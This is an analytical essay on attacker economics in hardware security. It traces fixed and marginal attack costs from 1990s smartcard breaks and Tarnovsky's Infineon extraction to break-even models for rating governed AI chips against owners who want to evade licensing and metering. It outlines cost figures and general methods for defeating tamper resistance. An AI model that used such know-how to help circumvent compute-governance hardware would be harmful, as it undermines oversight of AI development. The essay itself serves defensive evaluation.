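# Fixed and marginal attacker costs in hardware security, and how to rate governed AI chips by them

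## The two costs of attacking a chip, and the early work that exposed them

Tamper resistance makes physical or logical interference with a chip costly, slow or detectable. Engineers build it into bank cards, pay-television decoders, SIM cards and other devices that hold a secret and then leave the manufacturer's control. An attacker with enough money and time can probably get into any chip, so the useful measure of protection is how much of each the attacker has to spend.

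That spending has two parts. The fixed cost, written F, is what an attacker spends once to find an attack and make it repeatable. It covers research time, equipment and the sample chips that the research destroys. The marginal cost, written c, is what the attacker spends to apply a known attack to one more chip. A design can make one of these costs high and leave the other low. If a chip takes a year of laboratory work to defeat, but the finished attack then runs in a minute on any other copy, the design protects a large fleet for only that year. A large fleet of chips with a well-known flaw may be safer if exploiting the flaw takes a specialist a week for each chip.

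A class break is an attack that, once found, defeats every chip of a design at almost no further cost. Schneier (2017), in *Class Breaks*, illustrated the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. A flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can let an attacker make a key card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, people with no skill can do the same. A commenter on the essay objected that mechanical devices share flaws too, since a single crude method opens any padlock. But someone must still open each padlock individually, so the shared flaw removes the fixed cost for everyone and leaves the marginal cost unchanged. Only automation removes the marginal cost as well.

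### Governed AI chips, and why the owner may be the attacker

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor specialised for training and running AI models) with built-in hardware or firmware that reports on, limits or licenses its use. A licensing function lets the chip run certain computations only while its operator holds a valid licence. Metering records how much computation has gone into a model. Location checks estimate where the chip is and can stop it from working outside permitted areas. Most of these functions depend on attestation, a signed statement from the chip about its identity and state that others can check remotely.

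Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked out an ambitious version for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They propose sealing each accelerator and its memory in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. The guarantee processor can see the data and instructions going in and out, and it signs claims about them, such as that a model's training used less than a stated amount of computation. It can also enforce rules, such as a cap on training or a requirement that several states approve a large run, and it could block a chip whose owner had failed to install a firmware update within, say, three months. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key used to sign the claims, and can optionally disable the accelerator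 permanently.

Unlike most computer owners, the owner of a governed AI chip may want its defences to fail. A company might want to train beyond its licence, or a state might want to secretly break a promise to its rivals to limit training. Either would have the hardware in its own building, with its own engineers and no inspector present. An owner who obtained the signing key could also forge statements that pass the remote check. Petrie and colleagues therefore ask for enclosures that withstand state-level adversaries. They are confident that some variant of the proposal is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

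The distinction between the two costs matters for governed AI chips because large training runs use thousands of accelerators. An owner who wants the computing power for itself gains little from unlocking one chip, so it needs an attack it can afford to repeat.

### Anderson and Kuhn in 1996

The two costs first became apparent in smartcards and prepaid meters. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, surveyed attacks on such devices for a workshop on electronic commerce. Some of the attacks were their own, some came from pay-television pirates, and some had been known to professional chip testers for years. Pay-television companies and the designers of electronic purses were relying on tamper resistance, and Anderson and Kuhn complained that security researchers had hardly examined how much of it a given product offered.

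To describe the opponents they borrowed a classification that IBM had published in 1991 alongside the design of its own security products:

- **Class I, clever outsiders.** They are often very intelligent but may know too little about the system, and they may have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness rather than create one.
- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders.** They have specialised technical education and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often highly sophisticated tools.
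- **Class III, funded organisations.** They can assemble teams with complementary skills, pay for the most advanced analysis tools, and recruit class II people to help.

The classes grade people and institutions but leave out how many devices an attacker means to break. They also imply a closer match between an attacker's status and equipment than Anderson and Kuhn found. A focused ion beam workstation, a machine that can cut and rebuild a chip's wiring, cost several million dollars at the time. Attackers with small budgets could rent time on one from semiconductor companies, and Anderson and Kuhn understood that some pay-television pirates already used such machines. Several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories existed worldwide, three of them in British universities, and class I attackers had sometimes gained access through student projects. The rental rate therefore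 matters more than the purchase price when estimating the cost of an attack.

Exposing the silicon of a smartcard took about $30 worth of pharmacy supplies and no knowledge beyond school chemistry. This was only the first step of a physical attack and did not by itself yield a key, but it showed that the plastic and resin around the chip added almost nothing to either the fixed or the marginal cost.

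Anderson and Kuhn regarded the critical question as whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Banks protected customers' PINs with a security module, in essence a safe with a small computer inside. A dishonest service engineer could have disabled its alarm on one visit and taken the keys on the next. Banks accepted this weakness because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled the engineers' visits. A pay-television company has no such control, because its subscribers take the cards home and a pirate can buy as many as he likes. Anderson and Kuhn assumed throughout that every attacker could obtain several examples of the target. It is natural to assume the same when the potential attacker owns a data centre full of governed AI chips.

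An attacker who has several specimens of a chip can destroy some of them to study its design. A team at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge had developed a system for reconstructing a chip's circuit from images of its layers. The team used it to reverse-engineer the Intel 80386, a mainstream personal-computer processor of the late 1980s, in two weeks. Such a job usually consumed about six specimens. This work is a fixed cost, because the resulting circuit diagram is valid for every 80386 ever made. According to Anderson and Kuhn, well-funded laboratories had a standard way to read keys out of a chip once they knew its layout, but they would have to repeat that step on each chip whose key they wanted.

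### The Dallas chip

The paper's main example was the DS5002FP, a microcontroller from Dallas Semiconductor that manufacturers used in payment terminals and pay-television systems. A European signals security agency had described the chip's series as the most secure processors on general sale. The chip kept its programs encrypted in external memory. Each device had its own secret key, which an alarm could erase through a dedicated pin.

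Kuhn broke it in a student hardware laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. He used an ordinary personal computer, a read-out circuit built from less than 100 dollars of standard parts, and a test clip that cost about 200 dollars. He designed the equipment and software and ran the experiments in less than three months. The attack bypassed the physical protection and did not depend on any weakness in the encryption algorithms. Kuhn used it to extract all the secrets of some pay-television systems and to open a code lock that the German Federal Agency for Information Technology Security had supplied as a challenge. On IBM's scale he was a class I opponent, an outsider with modest tools.

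Nearly all the costs in that account are fixed, because Kuhn could attack a second chip with the same circuit and the same knowledge. The parts cost 300 dollars, but the larger expense was up to three months of a very able person's time, which Anderson and Kuhn did not price.

The attacker had to connect the equipment to every device he wanted to read, because each had its own key and the secrets of one were useless against another. The published figures give a rough idea of how long each repetition took. The equipment made more than 300 trials a second, and the longest single search covered at most 65,536 possibilities, so that search took under four minutes. The real attack was somewhat more complicated than the published outline, and no total time for a further chip was published. Even if the estimate is well off, repeating the attack took far less time than discovering it, something like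 minutes or hours rather than months.

If Dallas had put the same key in every device, the first extraction would have exposed them all, and the marginal cost would have fallen to that of copying a number. Designers have good reason to insist on unique keys, which prevent this. Schneier (1998) argued in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* that a hacker who reverse-engineers one smartcard should learn that card's secrets but nothing that helps with the others. The Dallas chip met this requirement only in part, because extracting one chip's key did not reveal the others but did teach the attacker a method that worked on them. No allocation of keys can prevent an attacker from reusing a method. With unique keys, the marginal cost is at least that of repeating the method on each chip. This minimum depends on how long the method takes and whether it needs a laboratory, and for the DS5002FP it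 was very low.

### Cost, delay and the shared secret

Anderson and Kuhn concluded that it was imprudent to expect any chip to keep its design or contents from a capable and motivated opponent. A senior official at an unnamed agency read an early draft and agreed, adding that the most a designer could do was to "impose cost and delay". A senior scientist at a leading chip maker said something similar. These are the private opinions of two anonymous people, not measurements, but both had reason to know. Their view changes the question from whether a chip is secure to how much cost and delay it imposes on an attacker.

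The paper's second conclusion concerned universal secrets, which are keys that every device in a system holds. Most electronic wallets of the time stored such keys in retailers' terminals, so an attacker who opened one terminal could endanger the whole system. The paper's advice was to make sure that losing a moderate number of devices would not be disastrous, and to plan for operation after the secrets leaked. Public-key cryptography would help by reducing the universal secrets to a few certification keys, which the operator could guard heavily. Nuclear weapons designers had faced the same problem decades earlier. Maintenance work could expose the arming code of an atomic demolition charge, so they gave each small batch of weapons its own code. Sharing a key within a batch limits how many devices one extracted key compromises, and the attacker bears the marginal cost once per batch, rather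 than once per device as with unique keys.

Anderson and Kuhn also used nuclear weapons as an upper limit for what protection can achieve. The weapons' designers assumed that a renegade government would sacrifice some stolen bombs, and some technicians, to obtain a single usable one. The reasoning is the same as for the six 80386 specimens, but the losses are far greater. The defences included mechanisms that wrecked the weapon when someone tampered with it, and armed forces still guarded the weapons. Anderson and Kuhn judged the expense and inconvenience to be orders of magnitude beyond what even major banks would tolerate.

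They knew of only two devices designed to resist a class III opponent with unsupervised access, both for arms control. One was a missile sensor for the SALT II treaty, which never went into use. The other was a package of seismic sensors for verifying a test ban. It sat in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole backfilled with concrete, so solid that the seismometers would probably detect any interference, and inspectors could make random visits. From these cases they tentatively concluded that a device can be left with the opponent if the aim is only to detect tampering with some positive probability, provided it has massive construction and is subject to surprise inspections. They thought that preventing the loss of a key with near certainty called for both explosives and a guard.

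The rule is directly relevant to governed AI chips, which would also be held by the party under verification. Detection is the more modest goal, because the hardware has to do much less if an inspector only needs to find out afterwards that somebody opened an enclosure than if a treaty would collapse when one signing key leaked. Petrie and colleagues' design leans towards the harder goal, since it relies on destroying the key before an intruder can read it.

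The 1996 paper reports prices, durations and numbers of specimens one attack at a time. It contains no equation and never separates what an attacker pays once from what he pays per device. Later writers added the model of fixed and marginal costs, along with a formula for the attacker's profit.

### Cheaper tools and repeatable attacks, 1997 to 1999

The following year, Anderson and Kuhn came closer to defining tamper resistance. In *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (1997), they wrote that it can be measured by the time and cost that a product's protective mechanisms impose on the attacker. They called estimating these penalties an important problem and noted that their bibliography on it was short. They kept IBM's three classes of attacker and set out to show how much the lower two could do.

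A state-of-the-art semiconductor laboratory cost millions of dollars, but the tools in the new paper were much cheaper. Many university engineering departments had microprobes, fine needles that make contact with a chip's wiring, and biologists used laser cutter microscopes. Undergraduates could use both unsupervised, and other class I attackers could buy them for a few thousand dollars at most. A manufacturer's development kit for smartcards, with full documentation and real specimens to practise on, typically cost a few thousand more. Some attacks needed no equipment. One bank had its security module modified for a single batch job and left the modification in place. About a year later, a programmer noticed that it allowed him to work out any customer's PIN, and he reported it. Not every attacker has to pay the fixed cost, because people occasionally discover an attack by accident.

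The 1997 paper also bears on marginal cost. One family of low-budget attacks works by briefly disturbing a running card so that it makes a mistake. An amateur could build the hardware at home, but the right settings varied between cards, so the attacker had to search for them again on each one. Small manufacturing differences thus gave every card a little protection that no designer had planned. That benefit could be lost if cards shared keys. Anderson and Kuhn had heard in a conference comment that a new electronic purse would have only 10,000 different secret keys per issuing bank. Criminals who collected those keys one at a time through a dishonest shop's terminal might soon be able to forge cards for a substantial share of the bank's customers, including many whose cards had never been near the shop.

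Kuhn (1999) clearly described attacks as expensive to begin and cheap to continue. In *Smartcard Hardware Tampering Paper*, an e-mail of 27 May 1999 to two cryptography mailing lists, he wrote that skilled technicians could begin microprobing with "little more than ten thousand euros" and could then repeat the attacks "at rather low cost". The e-mail announced a paper that he and Oliver Kömmerling, who worked at a German security research firm, had published at a smartcard workshop in Chicago earlier that month. The surviving copy of the e-mail is in the archive of a German list under the name of Axel Horns, who only forwarded it.

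*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) put the cost of a complete new microprobing workstation at tens of thousands of dollars, and the most luxurious ones at over a hundred thousand. A patient and skilled buyer could assemble the necessary tools second-hand for less than ten thousand. A modern ion beam workstation cost under half a million dollars, compared with the several million that Anderson and Kuhn had quoted three years earlier, and time on one could be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour. The two papers may describe different machines, so the comparison does not establish a rate of decline, but both indicate that people who could never have bought such a machine could still use one.

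Their account of how pirates worked matters more for the theory than the prices do. Invasive attacks, in which the attacker opens the chip's package and probes the silicon, took hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroyed the packaging of each card. They required little prior knowledge, and similar techniques worked on a wide range of products. Non-invasive attacks, which leave the card unharmed, usually required detailed knowledge of the processor and its software. Once prepared, they could usually be repeated within seconds on another card of the same type, with equipment that was cheap to copy. Pirates therefore often began with invasive work on a few cards and used what they learned to develop a fast non-invasive attack for the rest. Kömmerling and Kuhn had seen this happen many times in the pay-television market.

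Each attack path, meaning one complete way of defeating a chip's protection, therefore has its own fixed cost and marginal cost, and an attacker can spend more at the start to pay less on every later chip. Opening each card may be good enough for an attacker who wants the secrets of three, but one who wants the secrets of thirty thousand has every reason to pay for further research. An evaluator who prices only the laboratory attack on a single chip will overestimate what a large-scale attacker pays per chip.

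The same paper explains which systems are harmed most by key theft. A bank can revoke a stolen key, and the holder of a payment card already has all the access that its key provides, so the card mainly needs to show traces of the theft. A device that protects something from its own holder, as in copyright enforcement and some electronic cash schemes, has to resist attack, because the whole system may collapse once a few devices are compromised. Governed AI chips are in this second group.

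The 1999 prices do not carry over directly to AI chips. Most smartcards sold then had only two layers of metal wiring and features of half a micrometre or more, and Kömmerling and Kuhn already expected denser chips to require more expensive tools. Smartcards also had no built-in power supply, so an attacker could disable the alarm before switching the card on. Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection for cards against careful work with an ion beam. They had much more confidence in larger security modules with an internal battery, which can erase their secrets at any time. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI accelerators is more like those modules than a card.

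## Writing down the attacker's costs and gains

Take an attacker who breaks n chips of one design by a single attack path. He spends F once and c on each chip, so his total cost is F + cn. On a graph this is a straight line, the cost line, which starts at F and climbs by c with every chip. In return he gains vn. The value per chip, v, is what one broken chip brings him over his best alternative source of computing power, so an owner who could rent unrestricted computing elsewhere for slightly more money gains only the difference. Profit is the gain minus the cost:

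profit = vn − (F + cn) = n(v − c) − F

Each chip contributes a margin of v − c, and the margins together have to repay F. Setting the profit to zero and solving for n gives the break-even scale, the number of chips at which the attacker has recovered his fixed cost:

break-even scale = F / (v − c)

Dividing the total cost by n gives the average cost per chip:

average cost = F/n + c

The first term shrinks as the attacker spreads F over more chips, while the second stays the same. The attack is profitable when the average cost is below v.

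The fleet size, N, is the number of chips of one design that the attacker can reach and use, so n cannot exceed N. As long as c is below v, every further chip adds to the profit, so an attacker who finds the attack worthwhile will want to break the whole fleet. If the break-even scale is larger than N, there are too few chips to repay the cost of the research.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI rules in hardware, gives a similar test in words. It requires tamper resistance to make circumvention more expensive than compliance for the adversaries in Tiers 1 and 2 of its threat model, though the resistance need not be absolute. In symbols, F + cn has to exceed vn for every n up to N. For Tier 3, the taxonomy instead requires that an attack leave evidence inspectors can find later. The formula has no term for that evidence, or for detection and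 patching, which can end an attack before the attacker has reached all N chips.

### How the marginal cost compares with the value

When c is close to zero, the break-even scale is roughly F/v and the average cost falls towards zero as n grows. In this case, called a class break, the fixed cost is the chips' only protection, and an attacker will always recover it from a large enough fleet.

If c is well above zero but still below v, the attack can be profitable, but the average cost per chip never falls below c, however many chips the attacker breaks. The break-even scale is very sensitive to c when c is close to v. If v is $10,000, raising c from $8,000 to $9,000 halves the margin per chip and doubles the number of chips the attacker needs to break even. Raising c from $1,000 to $2,000 increases that number by only an eighth.

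If c is above v, the attack loses money at any scale, because each chip broken adds a loss of c − v to the fixed cost F. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, gives the example of using dogs' names to get into bank accounts. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. If c equals v, each chip covers its own cost but contributes nothing toward F.

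Because the total cost is F + cn, adding one dollar to F raises it by one dollar, while adding one dollar to c raises it by n dollars. For an attacker who wants 10,000 chips, a measure that adds $50 of work per chip raises the total cost by as much as one that adds $500,000 to the research. This comparison leaves out the manufacturer's costs. The manufacturer has to pay for an extra protective part in every chip, but pays for better design work only once.

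### Witteman's three business cases

Marc Witteman of the Dutch security company Riscure used this formula, with different letters, in a summer-school lecture. *When Hardware Attacks scale* (Witteman, 2017) applies it to three known kinds of attack. In the first, criminals put a device between a stolen payment card and the shop's terminal to get round the PIN check. In the second, they break into a retailer's network to collect cardholders' details. In the third, called card sharing, they pass on the short-lived keys that a legitimate card produces, so that many households can watch pay television on one subscription.

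The first five columns of figures below contain his inputs and the profit recomputed from them. The same inputs determine the average cost and the break-even scale, which is rounded up to a whole number.

| Attack | F | c | v | n | Profit | Break-even scale | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card man-in-the-middle | €30,000 | €100 | €500 | 100 | €10,000 | 75 | €400 |
| Retail hack | €20,000 | €1 | €25 | 10,000 | €220,000 | 834 | €3 |
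| Pay-TV card sharing | €10,000 | €10 | €100 | 1,000,000 | €89,990,000 | 112 | €10.01 |

The profits match Witteman's, except that he rounded the last one to €90 million. He called his inputs examples, they are all round numbers, and the slides give no source for them, so the table demonstrates the formula but is not evidence of what criminals earn.

The attack on stolen cards has the highest value per target but the lowest profit, because there are only 100 cards. The first 75 cover the cost of the research, and the other 25 produce the €10,000 profit. Doubling the marginal cost to €200 or adding €10,000 to the fixed cost would eliminate that profit.

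Card sharing is far harder to discourage by raising the fixed cost F than by raising the marginal cost c. Doubling F would reduce the pirates' profit by about 0.01 per cent, while adding one euro to c would cost them €1 million, a hundred times their research budget. To make the business unprofitable, a defender would have to raise either F from €10,000 to €90 million or c from €10 to just under €100.

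Witteman considered the number of replications the key quantity and listed three limits on it: the number of potential victims, the effort each replication takes, and detection followed by the defender's response. In the 2019 version of the talk, he tied each cost to a phase of the attack. The fixed cost is that of identification (finding a vulnerability), which happens once. The variable cost, his term for the marginal cost, comes from exploitation (replicating the attack on a target), which happens repeatedly.

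### Chips A and B

Two hypothetical governed AI chips, with illustrative figures, show what the formula implies for a fleet of accelerators. An attack on chip A costs $20 million to develop and then $100 per chip. An attack on chip B costs $5 million to develop and then $8,000 per chip. For both, v is $10,000 and N is 10,000 chips.

The margin on chip A is $9,900, so the attacker breaks even at 20,000,000 / 9,900, or about 2,021 chips. The margin on chip B is $2,000, and the attacker breaks even at 2,500 chips.

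| Chips broken (illustrative) | Total cost, A | Total cost, B | Profit, A | Profit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20.01m | $5.80m | −$19.01m | −$4.80m |
| 1,000 | $20.10m | $13.00m | −$10.10m | −$3.00m |
| 2,500 | $20.25m | $25.00m | $4.75m | $0 |
| 5,000 | $20.50m | $45.00m | $29.50m | $5.00m |
| 10,000 | $21.00m | $85.00m | $79.00m | $15.00m |

The two chips cost the same to break when 20,000,000 + 100n = 5,000,000 + 8,000n, or at about 1,900 chips. Chip A is more expensive to break below that number, and chip B is more expensive above it. An evaluator who buys one sample of each and pays a laboratory to defeat it will report that A is about four times as expensive to break. For the whole fleet, B is about four times as expensive, at $85 million against $21 million for A.

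At the crossing point the average cost is about $10,630 per chip, slightly more than v. A buyer interested only in profit would not attack either chip at that scale, so B is the better-protected design at every scale where he could make a profit. Chip A's advantage matters against attackers who want a few chips for something other than computing power, perhaps to extract a signing key. The ranking also depends on v. If a broken chip were worth $30,000 to the attacker, the lines would still cross near 1,900 chips, but an attack on B would break even at 228 chips and an attack on A at 669.

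The cost lines also show how many chips an attacker can break on a given budget. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) defines tamper-resistant measures as those that raise the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all. On the illustrative figures, an attacker with $10 million cannot break a single chip A, but he can break 625 of chip B if he is willing to lose money on them. With $25 million, he can break either all 10,000 of chip A, with $4 million left, or 2,500 of chip B. Whether a design counts as tamper-resistant against a given budget therefore depends on how many chips the evaluator assumes the attacker needs to break.

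Neither design is safe for a fleet of 10,000 chips. The designer of chip A could make the attack unprofitable by raising F from $20 million to $99 million, or by keeping F the same and raising c from $100 to $8,000, which is chip B's marginal cost. With the second change, the attacker would break even at 10,000 chips, the size of the fleet.

### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

An evaluator often has no figure for either cost but does know whether someone has to work on each target separately. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used that difference to explain why so few internet users come to harm although most neglect basic precautions. His 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of users attacked, from non-scalable ones, which need effort for each user. If C(n) is the cost of attacking n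 users, then C(2n) is less than 2C(n) for a scalable attack and equals 2C(n) for a non-scalable one. A later paper of his, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable only if C(2n) is *much* less than 2C(n), and counts everything else as non-scalable.

Any attack with a fixed cost meets the looser condition, since one campaign against 2n chips costs exactly F less than two separate campaigns against n. Whether it meets the stricter condition depends on how large cn is relative to F. With the illustrative figures, going from 5,000 to 10,000 chips raises the attacker's total cost by about 2 per cent for chip A and 89 per cent for chip B. Herley's labels fit well here, with A scalable and B non-scalable, but they can change with the range of n. Going from one to two million chips would raise the cost of attacking A by 83 per cent, because at $100 per chip the total marginal cost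 would exceed the research cost. Herley wrote that any linear component in the cost makes the strict condition impossible to meet, which is right for two billion internet users but too severe for a fleet of ten thousand chips.

A documented spam campaign shows how much the two kinds of attack can differ in reach. The senders earned $2,800 from 350 million e-mails. If that only just covered their costs, a rival with the same budget who spent an hour at the minimum wage on each victim could have reached 386 people. In one phishing experiment that Herley cited, generic messages fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones 72 per cent, but a 4.5-fold improvement does not make up for reaching nearly a million times fewer people. An attacker who works on victims individually therefore has to choose ones worth far more than average, which is possible only if the value is concentrated in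 a few people and visible from outside.

Someone attacking a fleet of identical accelerators cannot make up for a high marginal cost by targeting only the most valuable chips, because every chip is worth about the same.

In other respects governed AI chips suit the attacker better than internet users do. Herley argued that many technically possible attacks don't happen because criminals must find people worth attacking and then turn access into money. An owner that breaks its own chips avoids both tasks, because it already has the chips and uses the computing power itself. Herley also classed physical attacks that need proximity as non-scalable, because getting close to a million users costs far more than getting close to one. The chips in a data centre are in the same few halls, so proximity costs almost nothing and only the work on each chip remains. His conclusion that most users never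 experience most attacks therefore does not carry over to these fleets.

The division is still useful for a first sorting of attack paths and for seeing what a countermeasure does. Herley's example of a good countermeasure is address space layout randomisation, which places a program's parts at unpredictable positions in memory and, in his view, turns scalable attacks into non-scalable ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes something comparable in hardware. Thousands of small security blocks, spread over the chip, would each block part of its computation unless the owner had a valid licence. To get round them physically, an attacker would need to make thousands of high-precision edits on every chip. If that estimate is right, the measure mainly raises c, because an attacker who knew where all the blocks were would still have to make the edits. The proposal does not estimate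 what the edits would cost, so we cannot tell whether c would exceed v.

### Fleets with more than one design

The basic formula assumes that one attack works on every chip. Roy, Kadir and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Remote Attestation*, dropped that assumption in a model of small internet-connected devices such as irrigation controllers. They divided the devices into classes, so that all devices in a class share the same vulnerabilities and fall to the same exploit. The attacker pays once to develop an exploit for each class he targets and pays again for each device:

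total cost = sum over the classes attacked of (F for that class + c for each device attacked in it)

The model is a Stackelberg game. The defender moves first and decides how often to check each device by remote attestation. The attacker then picks his targets, knowing these frequencies. Each device's expected value in the game accounts for the chance of detection.

Roy and colleagues proved that the attacker can decide in two steps. For each class, he first assumes he has already paid for the exploit and marks every device whose expected value exceeds its own marginal cost. Then he adds up the margins on those devices and compares the sum with the fixed cost, F. The fixed cost affects only whether he attacks the class, not which devices he marks. A defender can therefore protect individual devices by making each one unprofitable to attack, or protect the whole class by keeping the sum of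 the margins below F. The second approach can work even if every device would be worth attacking once the exploit existed.

They also proved that the decisions for different classes are independent, so the effect of dividing a fleet is easy to calculate. Suppose the 10,000 chips of type B came in four incompatible designs of 2,500 each, with the same illustrative costs as before for each design. The attacker would only break even on each design, and his $15 million profit would disappear. For chip A, removing the profit would take five designs of 2,000, because 2,000 margins of $9,900 come to $19.8 million, just short of the $20 million he would have to spend on each design. This arithmetic assumes that research on one design is useless for the next. Designs from the same manufacturer probably share enough to make the second attack cheaper than the first, in which case the fleet's owner would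 need more designs.

In the numerical example of Roy and colleagues, the fixed cost does very little to deter the attacker. They drew figures at random for 50 devices in five classes of ten: a gain of 20 to 40 units per device, a cost of 15 to 40 for developing an exploit, and a cost of 1 to 3 for attacking each device. Even with the values worst for the attacker, he breaks even on the third device of a class if nobody checks, since 40 / (20 − 3) is about 2.4. Frequent enough attestation does deter him in their results. The figures are in arbitrary units and were not measured, so the example doesn't show how the two costs compare in real devices. The model's structure is right for a fleet that contains several designs or in which some chips are worth much more than others.

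### When the target has few users

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler version for criminals who attack software for money. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. The profit per exploit already subtracts what the attacker spends on each victim, so it equals v − c.

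Carlini and colleagues used the model to explain why criminals leave obscure software alone. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so the smaller target is a worse investment even though it is less well defended. They argued that large language models could change this by making simple flaws cheap to find in products with few users.

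A fleet of governed AI chips is a small user base by these standards, and part of its protection is that an attacker has few chips over which to spread the cost of research. Cheaper research would weaken that protection. At a tenth of the illustrative fixed cost, the attacker would break even at 203 chips instead of 2,021 for chip A, and at 250 instead of 2,500 for chip B. The average cost for B would still not fall below its marginal cost of $8,000 per chip, unless the work on each chip also became cheaper.

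Carlini and colleagues adapted their formula from one in *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), by Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags. In the 2017 formula, the attacker pays a fixed sum to develop the ransomware and a unit cost for effort, and the number of victims depends on how much effort he chooses to make. That form is preferable when the attacker can buy a higher success rate. In the 2025 version, the number of people affected is given, and failures reduce the value in proportion, so if a tenth of the attempts fail, the attacker loses a tenth of the value. This is reasonable for software, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but a failed attempt on an accelerator may destroy it.

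*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) also includes a variant in which willingness to pay differs between victims. The criminals' profit is what they collect from everyone who values their files at or above the asking price, minus a handling cost for each payment and a fixed cost for running the malware. In the chip market, this would describe a broker who develops a break and sells it to many owners. His revenue would depend on his price and on how many owners valued an unlocked chip above it. For an owner who breaks its own fleet, the plain formula with a single v is enough.

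Carlini and colleagues' version is convenient for comparing targets of very different sizes when the cost per victim is small. It works poorly for comparing protective designs, because the combined figure doesn't show whether a chip has a low value to the attacker or a high marginal cost. Designers can change the marginal cost far more easily than the value.

### Several attack paths into one chip

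So far each chip has had one attack path, but real designs have several. The threat table in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes reusing old licences, routing around the security blocks, extracting secrets and inserting a backdoor during design or manufacture. The costs of these attacks would differ greatly. Editing chips has a high cost per chip, whereas a backdoor might take years to arrange and then cost very little to use.

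A textbook rule that Herley quotes, the Principle of Easiest Penetration, tells defenders to assume that an intruder will take whatever way in is open. For an attacker who counts his costs, the easiest way in is the path with the lowest total cost for the number of chips he wants. If path k has a fixed cost F_k and a marginal cost c_k, the chip's real cost curve is

C(n) = the smallest of F_k + c_k n over all paths k

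On a graph, this curve follows whichever cost line is lowest at each n. Suppose researchers found two more ways into chip B. One has the same fixed and marginal costs as the attack on chip A. The other costs only $1 million to develop but $30,000 per chip.

| Chips wanted (illustrative) | Cheapest path | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 181 | $1m fixed, $30,000 per chip | $1.03m to $6.43m |
| 182 to 1,898 | $5m fixed, $8,000 per chip | $6.46m to $20.18m |
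| 1,899 to 10,000 | $20m fixed, $100 per chip | $20.19m to $21.00m |

With v at $10,000, an attacker can never profit from the path in the first row, because its marginal cost is three times that value. That path still determines the cost of breaking a single chip, and a laboratory test on one sample would probably find it first. The path in the last row determines the cost of breaking the whole fleet. If an attacker wants all 10,000 chips, discovering this path reduces the protection from $85 million to $21 million, and a test on one sample would not reveal the change.

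As n grows, the attacker moves only to paths with a higher fixed cost and a lower marginal cost. A path with higher fixed and marginal costs than another never appears on the curve. The designer gains nothing by strengthening such a path, or any path while a cheaper one stays open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that existing proposals overlook the chip area, power and design effort needed to resist side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power consumption. If a side-channel attack were the cheapest for a whole fleet, a stronger enclosure would not raise the cost curve unless it also blocked the signal.

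The curve applies to an attacker who knows from the start how many chips he wants. An attacker who changes methods partway, as Kömmerling and Kuhn's pay-television pirates did, has already spent the money for the first path, so he compares only the costs still ahead. In the example, an attacker already using the $8,000 path would save $7,900 on each remaining chip by switching to the $100 path, so the $20 million of new research would pay for itself if he had at least about 2,532 chips left to break. He would need fewer if the earlier work had taught him something he could use in the new attack, as it did for the pirates.

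An evaluator can draw the curve only from the attack paths that somebody has found and priced. An undiscovered path cannot raise the curve but may fall far below it, so the calculated cost is at best an upper limit on what the attacker will have to pay.

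## Estimating the cost of finding an attack

The fixed cost F includes specialist labour, equipment and sample chips, as well as failed approaches and the engineering that turns one success into a procedure other people can repeat. Estimates often omit the last two because a published attack usually describes only the approach that worked, and a researcher who only wants to show that an attack is possible can stop after the first success. An attacker who wants thousands of chips needs a method that technicians can follow without ruining many chips.

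### Tarnovsky's break of an Infineon chip

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the security consultancy Flylogic, explained at the Black Hat conference near Washington how he had extracted the secrets from an Infineon chip. The same family of chips included Infineon's Trusted Platform Module, which stores encryption keys in personal computers.

According to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), Tarnovsky spent six months on the project. He bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece to experiment on, and he needed a focused ion beam workstation. The magazine put the commercial cost of the reverse engineering at about $200,000. Tarnovsky said that once he had worked out the technique, he could get into a chip in six or seven hours. Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) says the work took nine months and used up many chips and needles, and that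 electron microscope time cost $350 an hour. IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Security Codes* also gives a figure of $200,000, but for the laboratory equipment alone.

If $200,000 was the commercial price of the whole job, it is a fair estimate of F. If it covered only equipment, F must also include six to nine months of an expert's time, though the equipment could be reused on the next chip. At $350 an hour, $200,000 would pay for about 570 hours of microscope time, so either reading is plausible. The time and cost figures apparently all come from Tarnovsky, through reporters.

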